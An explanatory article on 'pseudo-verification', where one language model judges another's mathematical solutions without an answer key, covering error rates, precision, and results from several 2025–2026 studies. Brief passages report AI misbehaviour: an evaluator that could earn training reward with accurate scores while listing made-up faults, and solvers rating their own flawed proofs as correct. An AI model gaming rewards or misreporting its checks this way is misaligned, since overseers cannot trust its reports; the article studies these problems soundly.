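# Checking mathematical reasoning with a language-model evaluator when there is no ground truth, and the limits its accuracy sets

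## Checking a solution without an answer key

In model-based pseudo-verification, one language model (the evaluator) judges a mathematical solution written by another (the solver) without an answer key. A language model is a program that produces text, like the one behind ChatGPT, and its solutions can run from a few lines to many pages of ordinary mathematical prose. The method is called "pseudo" because the evaluator can be wrong too. Ground truth, meaning whether the solution is correct, has to come from an answer key, an expert or a formal proof checker, and often none of these is available when somebody needs to decide whether to trust the solution.

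There are three ways to check a solver's output: run it, compare its final answer with a known one, or read the argument. In pseudo-verification, a language model reads the argument. This matters because the other two methods, which take less effort and are more objective, can't be used for a large part of mathematics.

### Running the output

Computer code can be checked by running it. A system that runs an output and reports pass or fail is an execution environment, and the usual example is a set of software tests. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real repair jobs from public Python projects, uses such tests. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, each problem comes with tests that fail on the broken code and pass once it is fixed properly, plus regression tests that pass both before and after, to confirm that the fix has not damaged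 anything else. The solver sees the code and a description of the fault, but not the tests, and gets credit only if every test passes.

Passing hidden tests is strong evidence that a patch is correct, but it falls short of ground truth because a finite set of tests cannot cover every input. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a hand-screened version of SWE-bench, and found that about a quarter of the Claude Opus 4.8 patches that passed every hidden test were still flawed. Tests can also reject correct patches. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found material faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working fix that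 uses another name fails. Because the audit covered only problems that o3 had trouble solving, the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower.

A computer cannot run a proof written in prose. It can redo the arithmetic or test a claimed formula on a few hundred values, but neither check establishes that each step follows from the earlier ones.

### Comparing the final answer

Many competition problems have numerical answers. On the AIME, an American high-school contest, every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so a simple program can compare the solver's answer with the key. Developers have relied heavily on this kind of check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) credit training that rewards correct final answers with raising models from poor to near-perfect results on contests like the AIME within a year.

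Comparing a final answer with an answer key can't always show whether a solution is correct. When the task is to prove a theorem, the question already states the conclusion, so only the derivation can be graded. Open problems have no key. Even when a key exists, a solver can reach the right answer through flawed logic or through errors that cancel out.

A solution can reach the right answer through invalid reasoning. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns of this in the work of a small model whose training had rewarded only final answers. It illustrates one with the calculation that cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. The most frequent pattern was applying an operation without checking that it was legitimate, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0, in a problem where x turns out to be 2.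 A solver may also find x = −5 when the true value is 5, and still answer correctly because the question asks for |x|. It may test n = 1, 2 and 3 and state a rule for all n, or assume that a triangle is equilateral when the problem does not say so and the extreme case happens to be the equilateral one. The "miracle steps" of the title are passages where a confused derivation suddenly produces the correct expression without justification.

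To find out what causes miracle steps, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without showing any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems where the model had reached the correct answer through other kinds of unsound reasoning. They suspect that the model has partly memorized answers from its training text. Luck alone is unlikely to explain these results, even with 64 guesses, because the answers in these benchmarks range over hundreds of integers or over algebraic expressions.

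A right answer can rest on wrong reasoning. For *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students read solutions to 146 olympiad-type problems with definite answers. The solvers got 117 of the answers right (80.1%), but the students found sound reasoning in only 39.7% of the solutions. On the 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the solvers got 13 answers right, and the reasoning was unsound in all 13.

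Those solvers, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, are now old, and the gap has probably narrowed since. Mang and colleagues tested stronger models from 2025 on 32 questions, chosen because every right answer their small model had given to them rested on unsound reasoning. Bad reasoning lay behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the questions were selected for this fault, these are not rates for ordinary problems, but they show that the best models of that year still had it.

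Occasionally, a solution has correct working but a wrong final answer. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey by Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), includes a solution to a word problem about two daughters planting flowers. The working correctly arrives at 5 flowers each, but the last line gives the answer as 6. Grading this solution against an answer key would give no credit for the correct working.

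### Reading the argument

The remaining option is to grade the reasoning itself. Guo and colleagues define a solution's reasoning as correct if and only if each step follows logically from the problem statement and the steps before it. In principle, checking this requires no answer key. Shao and colleagues point out that people can find faults in a proof without a reference solution, which makes work on open problems possible.

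Having people check solutions is labour-intensive. Guo and colleagues' readers had competition experience and official solutions to consult, but every annotation in their dataset of 204 problems still went through three rounds of review, each with a different expert. Solvers write solutions far faster than any such team can read them.

The term pseudo-verification comes from *DIANOIA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), where it means a structured report from a dedicated language-model evaluator that analyses a solution without access to the ground truth. In their ranking, pseudo-verification can reveal at least as much about correctness as unstructured self-critique, in which a model comments on whether a solution looks right, and at most as much as feedback from execution.

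The lower half of that ranking is an empirical guess. A dedicated prompt and a fixed report format should help, but may not. Shao and colleagues have some supporting evidence. When they asked a model to write a proof and assess it in one go, the model tended to call the proof correct even when a separately trained evaluator easily found flaws.

The upper half of the ranking holds by construction, because Yang and colleagues compare the evaluator with tests that fully determine correctness. Evidence from SWE-bench suggests that real test suites do not always do this. A good evaluator could therefore be more informative than a bad set of tests, and the ranking is best read as a comparison with ideal execution.

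### Formal proof checkers

Formal proof checkers give mathematics something close to an execution environment. These programs verify a proof mechanically, provided that someone has written it in a language the program can process. The one most mathematicians use is Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and formal proofs. Lean's core component, the kernel, accepts a proof only if it follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms already declared. Much of what a proof needs is in Mathlib, a shared library of over two million lines that covers most undergraduate mathematics and a good part of graduate mathematics.

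The kernel's acceptance settles whether the formal statement has a proof, but not what the statement means. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the everyday check is meaningful only if the formal statement matches the intended informal one, the people who wrote the imported libraries were honest, and nobody has added an unsound axiom. A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem exposes such an axiom, as well as any gap in the proof left with Lean's placeholder, `sorry`. No command can check whether the formal statement matches the informal one.

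Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a flawed one-line formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 refutes the claim. Lean compiles the statement anyway, because a statement doesn't have to be true to compile. Trying to prove it would expose this error, but would not expose a misstatement that is true and easier to prove than the intended theorem. For advanced topics, even reading the formal statement takes serious work. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib does not yet contain.

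Formalization used to require specialists, but language models have quickly changed that. Taylor, who calls himself probably the worst student in the Lean course he took, had two of his joint papers in Lean within a month of starting in February 2026, and he reports that the barrier has dropped a great deal since. Still, fewer than half of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with any Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. A person or a model still has to read any prose solution that has no formal version.

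### Error rates, base rate and precision

An evaluator that accepts or rejects solutions can reject a correct one or accept a wrong one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) defines two rates to measure these errors in any imperfect checker, including software tests. The true acceptance rate, T, is the share of correct solutions that the evaluator accepts. The false acceptance rate, F, is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. A perfect evaluator has T = 1 and F = 0. One that accepts at random has T = F, and its verdicts carry no information.

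A user who has just seen a solution accepted wants to know something else: how likely is it to be correct? That is the precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct. It depends on T and F but also on the base rate, p, the share of solutions that were correct before any checking:

precision = Tp / (Tp + F(1 − p))

Suppose a solver writes 100 solutions, 40 of them correct, and an evaluator with T = 0.9 and F = 0.2 judges them all.

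| | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator accepts | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Evaluator rejects | 4 | 48 | 52 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The evaluator accepts 48 solutions, of which 36 are correct and 12 are wrong. This 75% precision is a large improvement over picking a solution at random, which would give a correct one 40% of the time.

On an easier batch, with 80 correct solutions in 100, the same evaluator accepts 72 of the correct solutions and 4 of the 20 wrong ones, so its precision rises to about 95%. On a hard batch with only 10 correct solutions in 100, it accepts 9 correct ones and 18 wrong ones, and its precision falls to 33%. (The share of correct solutions can be even lower among claimed solutions to famous open problems.) The evaluator's overall agreement with ground truth is 88% on the easy batch and 81% on the hard one, so reporting only accuracy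 would hide almost all of the difference in precision.

The arithmetic is simpler in odds. Acceptance multiplies a solution's odds of being correct by T/F, which here is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. Odds of 40 to 60 become 3 to 1, and odds of 10 to 90 become 1 to 2. Because F is in the denominator, a small false acceptance rate raises the multiplier more than a high true acceptance rate does. Halving F from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles the multiplier, while raising T from 0.9 to 1 increases it only from 4.5 to 5.

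By the same measures, an answer key is a weak test of reasoning. In Guo and colleagues' data, 58 of the 146 solutions had sound reasoning, and the counts imply that all 58 also had the right answer. A checker that accepts every solution whose answer matches the key would therefore have a T of 1. But it would also accept 59 of the 88 unsound solutions, so F would be about 0.67 and precision just under 50%.

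Published figures often give precision without F, although precision also depends on the base rate. Yang and colleagues report that their evaluator had a precision of 94.0% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems with known answers, and that it accepted 86.6% of the correct solutions. Their solver, working alone, gets 83.6% of those problems right. With that as the base rate, the formula puts F near 0.28, which means the evaluator accepted more than a quarter of the wrong solutions. Its precision was high mainly because few solutions were wrong. This estimate is rough because the evaluator judged solutions that the solver wrote under several different instructions. With the same T and F and a base rate of 40%, precision would be about 67%.

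Even that assumes T and F stay the same on harder problems, and they may not. Iyengar found that language-model evaluators' accuracy varies with task difficulty, and so lets both rates vary from task to task.

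## What the evaluator is given and what it returns

DIANOIA is a system in which several copies of one language model propose solutions to a problem, criticize them and combine them into a final answer. Yang and colleagues designed it for programming and mathematics. On a programming task, the system runs each proposed program. Solutions to mathematics problems can't be run, so a language-model evaluator reads each one instead.

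### The diagnostic report

Yang and colleagues define the evaluator as a function of two inputs, the problem and a candidate solution. It returns a diagnostic report containing a verdict (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a written list of errors.

The evaluator receives short instructions to check whether the reasoning follows from the problem, whether the intermediate calculations are right, and whether the final answer follows from the reasoning. It must also list specific errors, including calculation mistakes, faulty logic and misreadings of the problem.

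Take an invented problem. A school buys 6 boxes of 24 pencils and gives 3 pencils to each of 40 pupils. How many pencils are left? A solver writes:

1. The school has 6 × 24 = 134 pencils.
2. It gives away 3 × 40 = 120 pencils.
3. It has 134 − 120 = 14 pencils left.

The right answer is 24. The solution passes the check on reasoning because its plan is sound, but it fails the check on calculations at step 1. It passes the check on the final answer because its answer, 14, matches its working. (The flower-planting solution would fail this check because it worked out 5 and then answered 6.) A good report would give a verdict of 0, a confidence of perhaps 0.97, and one error: 6 × 24 is 144, so step 3 should give 24.

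An evaluator that missed the slip would return a verdict of 1 and an empty list, possibly with the same confidence. Someone who sees only the report cannot tell whether the solution is sound or the evaluator overlooked an error.

The instructions ask the evaluator for a calibrated confidence, so verdicts given with 0.9 confidence should be right about 90% of the time, though in practice they may not be. If its confidence does track correctness, a user can lower the false acceptance rate, F, by accepting only solutions that the evaluator passes with high confidence. This also lowers the true acceptance rate, T.

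The order of the report may matter too, because a language model writes its output from beginning to end. In DIANOIA's format, the verdict comes before the errors. Yang and colleagues switched off the model's extended reasoning and told it to return only the report, so it had to give a verdict before writing any analysis. Shao and colleagues' evaluator instead discusses the key steps and any doubtful ones before giving a score. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, also have evaluators reason before they judge, because earlier work had found this more stable than a multiple-choice format.

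### Selection, repair and the stopping rule

DIANOIA works in four phases: propose, execute, review and synthesize. In the first, three solvers attempt the problem separately. Yang and colleagues tell one to take the shortest route, another to check every step and the third to try something unconventional, so that they are less likely to fail on the same problems. In the execute phase for mathematics, the evaluator writes a diagnostic report on each solution. A reviewer, which is another call to the model, then reads each solution with its report, lists strengths, weaknesses, risks and suggested fixes, and gives a score from 0 to 1. A synthesizer reads all of this and writes a new answer.

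Suppose two solvers find 24 pencils and one finds 14. Accurate verdicts are enough to discard the 14 and keep a 24. This is selection, and it works only if at least one solver was right. If all three find 14, a synthesizer needs the evaluator's list of errors to repair a solution. For example, after reading "6 × 24 is 144" in the list, it can redo the subtraction and get 24. If the evaluator rejects a wrong solution for an invented reason, selection is unaffected, but the synthesizer can be misled during repair.

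Yang and colleagues measured where correct final answers came from on MBPP, 500 short Python tasks checked by real tests instead of an evaluator. Of the correct final answers, 16.4% were identical to a correct proposal, 78.1% were newly written although at least one proposal was correct, and 5.5% were correct although every proposal had failed. Only the 5.5% are certainly repairs, since the programs in the 78.1% may just restate a correct proposal. Repair may be harder in mathematics, where the synthesizer works from an evaluator's judgment instead of a failed test.

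The synthesized answer goes back to the evaluator. If the evaluator accepts it, the system returns it. Otherwise the synthesizer writes another version using the new report, for up to three rounds. A false acceptance therefore ends the process with a wrong answer, even if rounds remain. A false rejection is less final, but it sends a correct answer back for rewriting, which can introduce errors. After the last rejection, the published algorithm rewrites the answer once more and returns it unchecked.

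Yang and colleagues prove that a process of this kind settles on a stable answer when complete, deterministic tests do the checking. For mathematics, they claim only that this holds approximately, because a fallible evaluator can approve a change that improves nothing.

### DIANOIA's results on mathematics problems

For the main experiments, Yang and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K and the 30 problems of AIME-2025. A program compared the final answers with the answer key.

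| Method | GSM8K | AIME-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Majority vote over five attempts | 86.4% | 56.7% |
| Best of three, chosen with the same evaluator | 87.0% | 73.3% |
| Layered synthesis, without a dedicated evaluator | 87.1% | 86.7% |
| Round-table discussion, without a dedicated evaluator | 89.8% | 70.0% |
| DIANOIA | 91.1% | 93.3% |

On GSM8K, DIANOIA gained 7.5 points over a single attempt, far more than chance would explain. The evaluator's contribution to that gain is less clear. Using the evaluator to choose the best of three solutions gained 3.4 points. Round-table discussion, in which several copies of the model debate and then vote, gained 6.2 points without a dedicated evaluator, and its confidence interval overlaps DIANOIA's.

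Some of the gain may come from more computation. With a newer Qwen model, DIANOIA read and wrote about 3,900 tokens (word fragments) per GSM8K problem and took 15 seconds, compared with about 440 tokens and under 3 seconds for one attempt. Yang and colleagues compared methods across a range of token budgets, but on MBPP, a programming benchmark.

On AIME, DIANOIA solved 28 problems and round-table discussion solved 21, a gap that looks more dramatic but is based on few problems. The 95% confidence interval for DIANOIA's score runs from 83.3% to 100%. The two methods had different outcomes on only nine problems, eight of them in DIANOIA's favour, and layered synthesis solved 26. Yang and colleagues call the AIME run a small-sample stress test and do not claim it shows that one model is better than another.

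They also measured errors inside the system. On GSM8K, as calculated earlier, the evaluator accepted more than a quarter of the wrong solutions. The reviewers, who saw the evaluator's reports, misjudged 17.5% of the solutions. On MBPP, where they saw the results of running the code, they misjudged 5.8%.

This threefold difference fits the idea that execution gives better evidence, but the two figures come from different tasks. The 17.5% is also less impressive than it sounds. If about 83.6% of the proposed solutions were right, as for a single attempt, a reviewer that approved everything would be wrong only 16.4% of the time. On MBPP, where a single attempt succeeds 76.0% of the time, approving everything would be wrong 24% of the time, and the reviewers clearly did better than that.

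Selecting answers with the evaluator stopped improving accuracy when the model changed. With the newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one attempt got 84.2% of GSM8K right and selecting the best of three got 83.8%, a loss of 0.4 points. With the older model, selection had gained 3.4 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that the evaluator could no longer rank the candidates reliably. The loss is only about five problems and could be chance, but the earlier gain did disappear. The full system still reached 91.0%, so the evaluator's reports may be more useful for rewriting candidates than for choosing among them.

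Another experiment casts some doubt on that reading. Yang and colleagues corrupted part of the evaluator's evidence on the first 100 GSM8K problems before the reviewers and synthesizer saw it. Accuracy stayed between 91% and 93% with up to 25% of the evidence corrupted, and fell to 88% at 30%. The reviewers and synthesizer may be good at catching false reports, or they may hardly use the reports. A run with no reports would help to separate these explanations. With 100 problems the sampling error is nearly three points, so even the fall to 88% is weak evidence of a threshold.

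None of these tests includes proofs, and only final answers are graded. GSM8K is also easy by current standards, so the evaluator's error rates on it may not hold for a ten-page argument.

### Verdict or grade

DIANOIA's evaluator returns a yes-or-no verdict on a whole solution. It receives no reference solution, has no special training and uses the same base model as the solver. Other researchers have varied each of these choices.

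A yes-or-no verdict doesn't rank the solutions it accepts, which is a problem when a user wants the best of several. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) tests grades from 0 to 7 instead, the scale used at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems, and human experts graded all 464. Various evaluators then each picked the proof they judged best for each problem. The proofs picked by a simple yes-or-no evaluator had an average expert grade of 2.48. Those picked by the best 0–7 evaluator averaged 4.14, close to the 4.62 that perfect selection would have given.

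The finer scale does not account for all of this improvement. The best evaluator also had a reference solution and a marking scheme, and its grade was the median of five runs. A 0–7 evaluator without these materials did much worse than those with a marking scheme.

Shao and colleagues use three scores. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with small errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap gets 0. A proof that relies on a published result without proving it cannot get 1. This rule is stricter than ordinary mathematical practice, where citing a known theorem is normal, so whether a proof is judged correct depends partly on how the evaluator's instructions define a complete proof.

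### Whole solution or single steps

*LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes the two types of evaluator then in use: outcome reward models, which give the whole solution one score, and process reward models, which score every step. Both returned numbers without explanations. Scoring each step shows where a solution goes wrong but requires many more training labels.

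The evaluator in *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reads a theorem and a numbered proof, writes out its reasoning, labels each step correct or incorrect, and gives an overall verdict. During training, it gets no reward if the verdict contradicts the labels.

Conventions differ on which steps count as incorrect. In the pencil solution, step 1 is wrong, step 2 is a correct calculation that doesn't depend on step 1, and step 3 subtracts correctly from a wrong total. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues label every step after the first error incorrect, so all three steps would be labelled incorrect. PRMBench, a collection of solutions with labelled steps, normally marks only the steps that contain errors. An evaluator trained under one convention would look less accurate than it is if it were scored under the other, so Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues score PRMBench by whether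 the evaluator finds the first error.

### With or without a reference solution

Grading a proof is easier when the evaluator has a known correct proof to compare it with or a marking scheme to follow. For one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the scheme awards 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for an argument by the pigeonhole principle, 2 for deducing that two neighbouring coefficients of a polynomial are zero, and 2 for proving a lemma about such polynomials. It also caps the total for particular gaps, for example at 5 for a flawed lemma.

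Ma and colleagues gave six models different combinations of these materials and compared the models' grades with those of experts on 435 proofs. The results for two of the models, on the 0–7 scale, are below. A positive bias means that the model graded too generously on average.

| Material given with the problem and proof | o3: average error | o3: bias | DeepSeek-R1: average error | DeepSeek-R1: bias |
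|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 1.68 | +0.92 | 2.84 | +2.58 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 | 2.74 | +2.45 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 | 1.30 | +0.42 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 1.36 | +0.73 |

All six models graded too generously without the extra material. The model o3 was too generous mainly to bad proofs, giving those that deserved 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. But it graded good proofs 0.8 points lower without the material than with it. Ma and colleagues suggest that a model without a reference struggles to judge how far a proof has progressed towards a solution. For a user who wants to reject wrong proofs, grading the worst proofs too high is more harmful than grading good ones lower.

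The marking scheme has an advantage in this experiment partly because the human experts used the same schemes. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme for the same problems, its agreement with the experts fell. A language model had written the original schemes from reference solutions, and the experts considered about 85% of them reasonable.

Strictly speaking, an evaluator with a reference solution is not doing pseudo-verification, because it has access to something close to the ground truth. Such evaluators are useful for grading competitions and homework. Open problems have no reference solution, so the relevant figures for them are in the table's first row.

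### Prompted or trained

The simplest way to get an evaluator is to prompt a general-purpose model, as Yang and colleagues did. *Multi-Agent Verification* describes a variant in which several prompted models each check a different aspect of a solution and give a yes-or-no approval, and a simple vote combines the results. Prompting requires no training, so a user can switch to a better model as soon as one appears.

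The evaluator's results depend on how its instructions are worded. Ma and colleagues found that o3 graded best when told to follow the marking scheme flexibly and give credit for valid alternative approaches, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini had smaller errors when told to apply it strictly. Choosing a stronger model had a much larger effect than changing the instructions.

Training can reduce this dependence, according to *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), by researchers at NVIDIA and two other institutions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. The trained evaluators did better on measures of proof grading, but their precision on problems with final answers did not improve. The researchers think this suggests that current models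 often reward style or correct-looking procedure instead of valid mathematics.

A trained evaluator's accuracy is limited by its labels, which for a long time were just "right" or "wrong". Gao and colleagues first trained their evaluator on 30,000 written explanations of why steps were right or wrong, and then on ordinary labels. When it chose among 256 solutions to each GSM8K problem, the chosen answer was right 87.3% of the time, up from 86.2% without the explanations. GPT-4 wrote the explanations, but its own judgments of steps were only 59.7% accurate on MATH, a set of harder problems, so Gao and colleagues gave it the correct labels and asked it only to explain them.

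Proofs need someone to label them, so Shao and colleagues had experts score proofs of olympiad-type problems, and rewarded the evaluator according to how close its score came to the expert's. But an evaluator could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while listing faults that were not there. They therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults exist and justify the score, and made its rating part of the reward. The meta-verifier's average rating of the quality of the evaluator's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. Because training rewarded the evaluator for high ratings from the meta-verifier, some of that rise may not reflect better reports.

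Others have tried to reduce the need for experts. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines agreement among several language models with human audits. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use no human labels. A model writes each step of a proof in both prose and Lean, and Lean's result becomes the label for the prose. A mathematically correct step can still fail in Lean, so a second model call is used to filter out these cases, but it misses some. In an audit of the two most common types of mathematical error, Claude Opus 5 judged 26 of 60 steps labelled wrong to be sound.

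Before training on these imperfect labels, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters labelled every step correctly in 48.2% of 200 test proofs. After training, it did so in 74.7%. Four much larger commercial models, which were prompted but not trained for this task, scored between 71.7% and 80.3%.

The small model did worse than the commercial models on proofs from other sources. On IMO-GradingBench, a set of olympiad proofs graded by people, its balanced accuracy (the average of T and 1 − F, which is 50% for guessing) was 66.4%, compared with 80.7% to 85.4% for the commercial models. Training the same small model to solve problems rather than check solutions barely changed its scores as an evaluator.

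### The solver's own model or another

The evidence mostly favors using separate models to solve problems and to check the solutions, though using one model for both is more convenient. Lu and colleagues compared 37 open models on nine sets of tasks, including GSM8K and AIME. Each model judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family (such as larger and smaller versions of Qwen3), and those of unrelated models. They measured the gain from checking as the evaluator's precision minus the solver's unaided accuracy. This gain was smallest when models judged their own solutions and usually largest when they judged those of other families.

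Stronger solvers were generally more accurate evaluators, but they were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or related models. With unrelated solvers, F fell slightly as the evaluator got better at solving problems. Lu and colleagues found smaller gains where the solver's and evaluator's solutions were similar, which suggests that an evaluator tends to approve reasoning like its own.

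They offer a further explanation for the newest models in their study. These models already check their work while solving, so a separate check by the same model has fewer errors left to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appear in 96% of Qwen3's outputs, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. Counting phrases is a crude measure, though, since a model can write "let me check" without checking anything.

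The results for proofs are more mixed. Ma and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro graded its own proofs 1.42 points too high on average, but o3's proofs almost exactly right. DeepSeek-R1 graded Gemini's proofs about as leniently as its own, and o3 graded its own 0.37 points too low. Still, all three evaluators made their largest errors on their own proofs, even though they had a reference solution and a marking scheme.

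## How well evaluators grade whole proofs

An evaluator's mistakes on GSM8K and AIME are easy to count because both have answer keys, but counting its mistakes on proofs requires experts to grade the same proofs. Several groups collected such grades in 2025 and 2026, and their results range from encouraging to poor. Much of the variation comes from how hard the proofs were to judge and what the evaluator was given.

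An evaluator grades blind if it sees only the problem and the proof, as in pseudo-verification. How well an evaluator grades with a reference solution or a marking scheme is a poor guide to how well it would grade blind.

### Blind grading

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) released IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 graded proofs. Google DeepMind's internal models wrote the proofs for 30 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and human experts graded each one from 0 to 7. The evaluator sorts each proof into one of four classes: correct (7 points), almost correct (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) or incorrect (0). The classes are about equal in size, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, 54.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 44.3%.

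These figures, from November 2025, make the evaluators look less accurate than they are. An evaluator gets no credit for a near miss, such as confusing a flawless proof with one that lost a single point. On average, o3's grades were off by about 1.4 points out of 7.

Most users only want to know whether a proof is correct. In April 2026, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues asked six models this yes-or-no question in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* They used three collections of olympiad-level proofs written by language models, including IMO-GradingBench, and counted a proof graded from 0 to 7 as correct only if experts had given it a 7. Balanced accuracy (the average of T and 1 − F) ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

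Those figures are averages over three sets of instructions, and the choice of set mattered a lot. One set required a strict step-by-step check, which lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points because the model started rejecting correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suspect that an evaluator reading step by step can miss the overall structure that resolves an apparent gap.

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a harder test called VerifierBench and ran newer models on it in July 2026. It has 888 proofs that language models wrote for problems from undergraduate courses, textbooks, doctoral qualifying exams and a university-level contest. Experts with PhD-level training read each proof to the end and distinguished fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones such as slips in notation.

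The table's main score is balanced F1, the harmonic mean of T and 1 − F. It stays close to the lower of the two, so an evaluator that accepts nearly every proof scores low. For the last column, a second model compared each evaluator's explanation with the experts' analysis.

| Evaluator | Correct proofs accepted (T) | Wrong proofs accepted (F) | Balanced F1 | Wrong proofs rejected for the right reason |
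|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.9% | 26.7% | 76.0 | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 74.1 | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 33.1% | 73.9 | 51.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8% | 36.9% | 70.9 | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 35.0% | 65.9 | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 64.4 | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 54.4 | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted almost every correct proof but also most of the wrong ones. When it accepts a proof, the odds that the proof is correct rise by a factor of only about 1.6, compared with about 3 for GPT-5.5. If one proof in ten is correct, a proof has about a 15% chance of being correct if Claude Opus 4.8 accepts it, and about 25% if GPT-5.5 does.

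These error rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary proofs. Kong and colleagues had a smaller model judge each candidate proof several times and kept only the proofs on which its verdicts varied, which removed the obvious cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro's balanced accuracy on VerifierBench works out to 71.5%, about 16 points below its average on the olympiad proofs. Either the selection or the more advanced mathematics could explain much of that drop.

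The last column matters when a solver uses the list of errors to repair its proof. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the wrong proofs, but for about a quarter of those rejections its explanation did not match the experts' well enough to count.

In one analysis, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 correct proofs. Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness, meaning that it treated customary omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless notation as real errors. The wrong proofs it accepted mostly contained false or unjustified inferences (66%) or were incomplete or badly connected (22%).

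Training on expert labels seems to help. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert annotations plus 1,200 repaired proofs. On 94 proofs kept out of training, it reached a balanced F1 of 79.1 in a single pass, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. The sample is small, and although the skill carried over to new proofs, it may not carry over to new kinds of problem.

### What a reference solution and a marking scheme add

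The clearest measurements of each aid come from the experiment by Ma and colleagues described earlier. Their dataset, ProofBench, was published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It contains proofs attempted by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for 145 problems from six competitions between 2022 and 2025. Five experts with experience of national olympiads or the Putnam, an American university contest, graded the proofs. The table shows the share of proofs for which each evaluator's grade was within one point of the experts' grade.

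| Evaluator | Problem and proof only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.5% | 65.3% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 57.0% | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| o4-mini | 49.5% | 61.3% | 69.5% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.6% | 39.9% | 70.0% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.5% | 30.3% | 68.5% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 36.0% | 50.4% | 39.7% |

On average, a reference solution alone added 7 points. A marking scheme alone added 26, partly because the experts had used the same scheme. Once an evaluator had the marking scheme, adding the reference solution helped only o3.

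ProofGrader, the five-run evaluator that did best at choosing among 16 proofs, is o3 with both aids. It came within one point of the experts on 77.7% of proofs, with an average error of 0.93 points. Ma and colleagues read 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs differed from the expert grade by two points or more. They found that the evaluator gave too many points to proofs that followed the outline of the marking scheme or used advanced methods, even when a central claim was false. It gave too few to otherwise correct proofs with an early mistake, and it sometimes deducted points twice for the same flaw.

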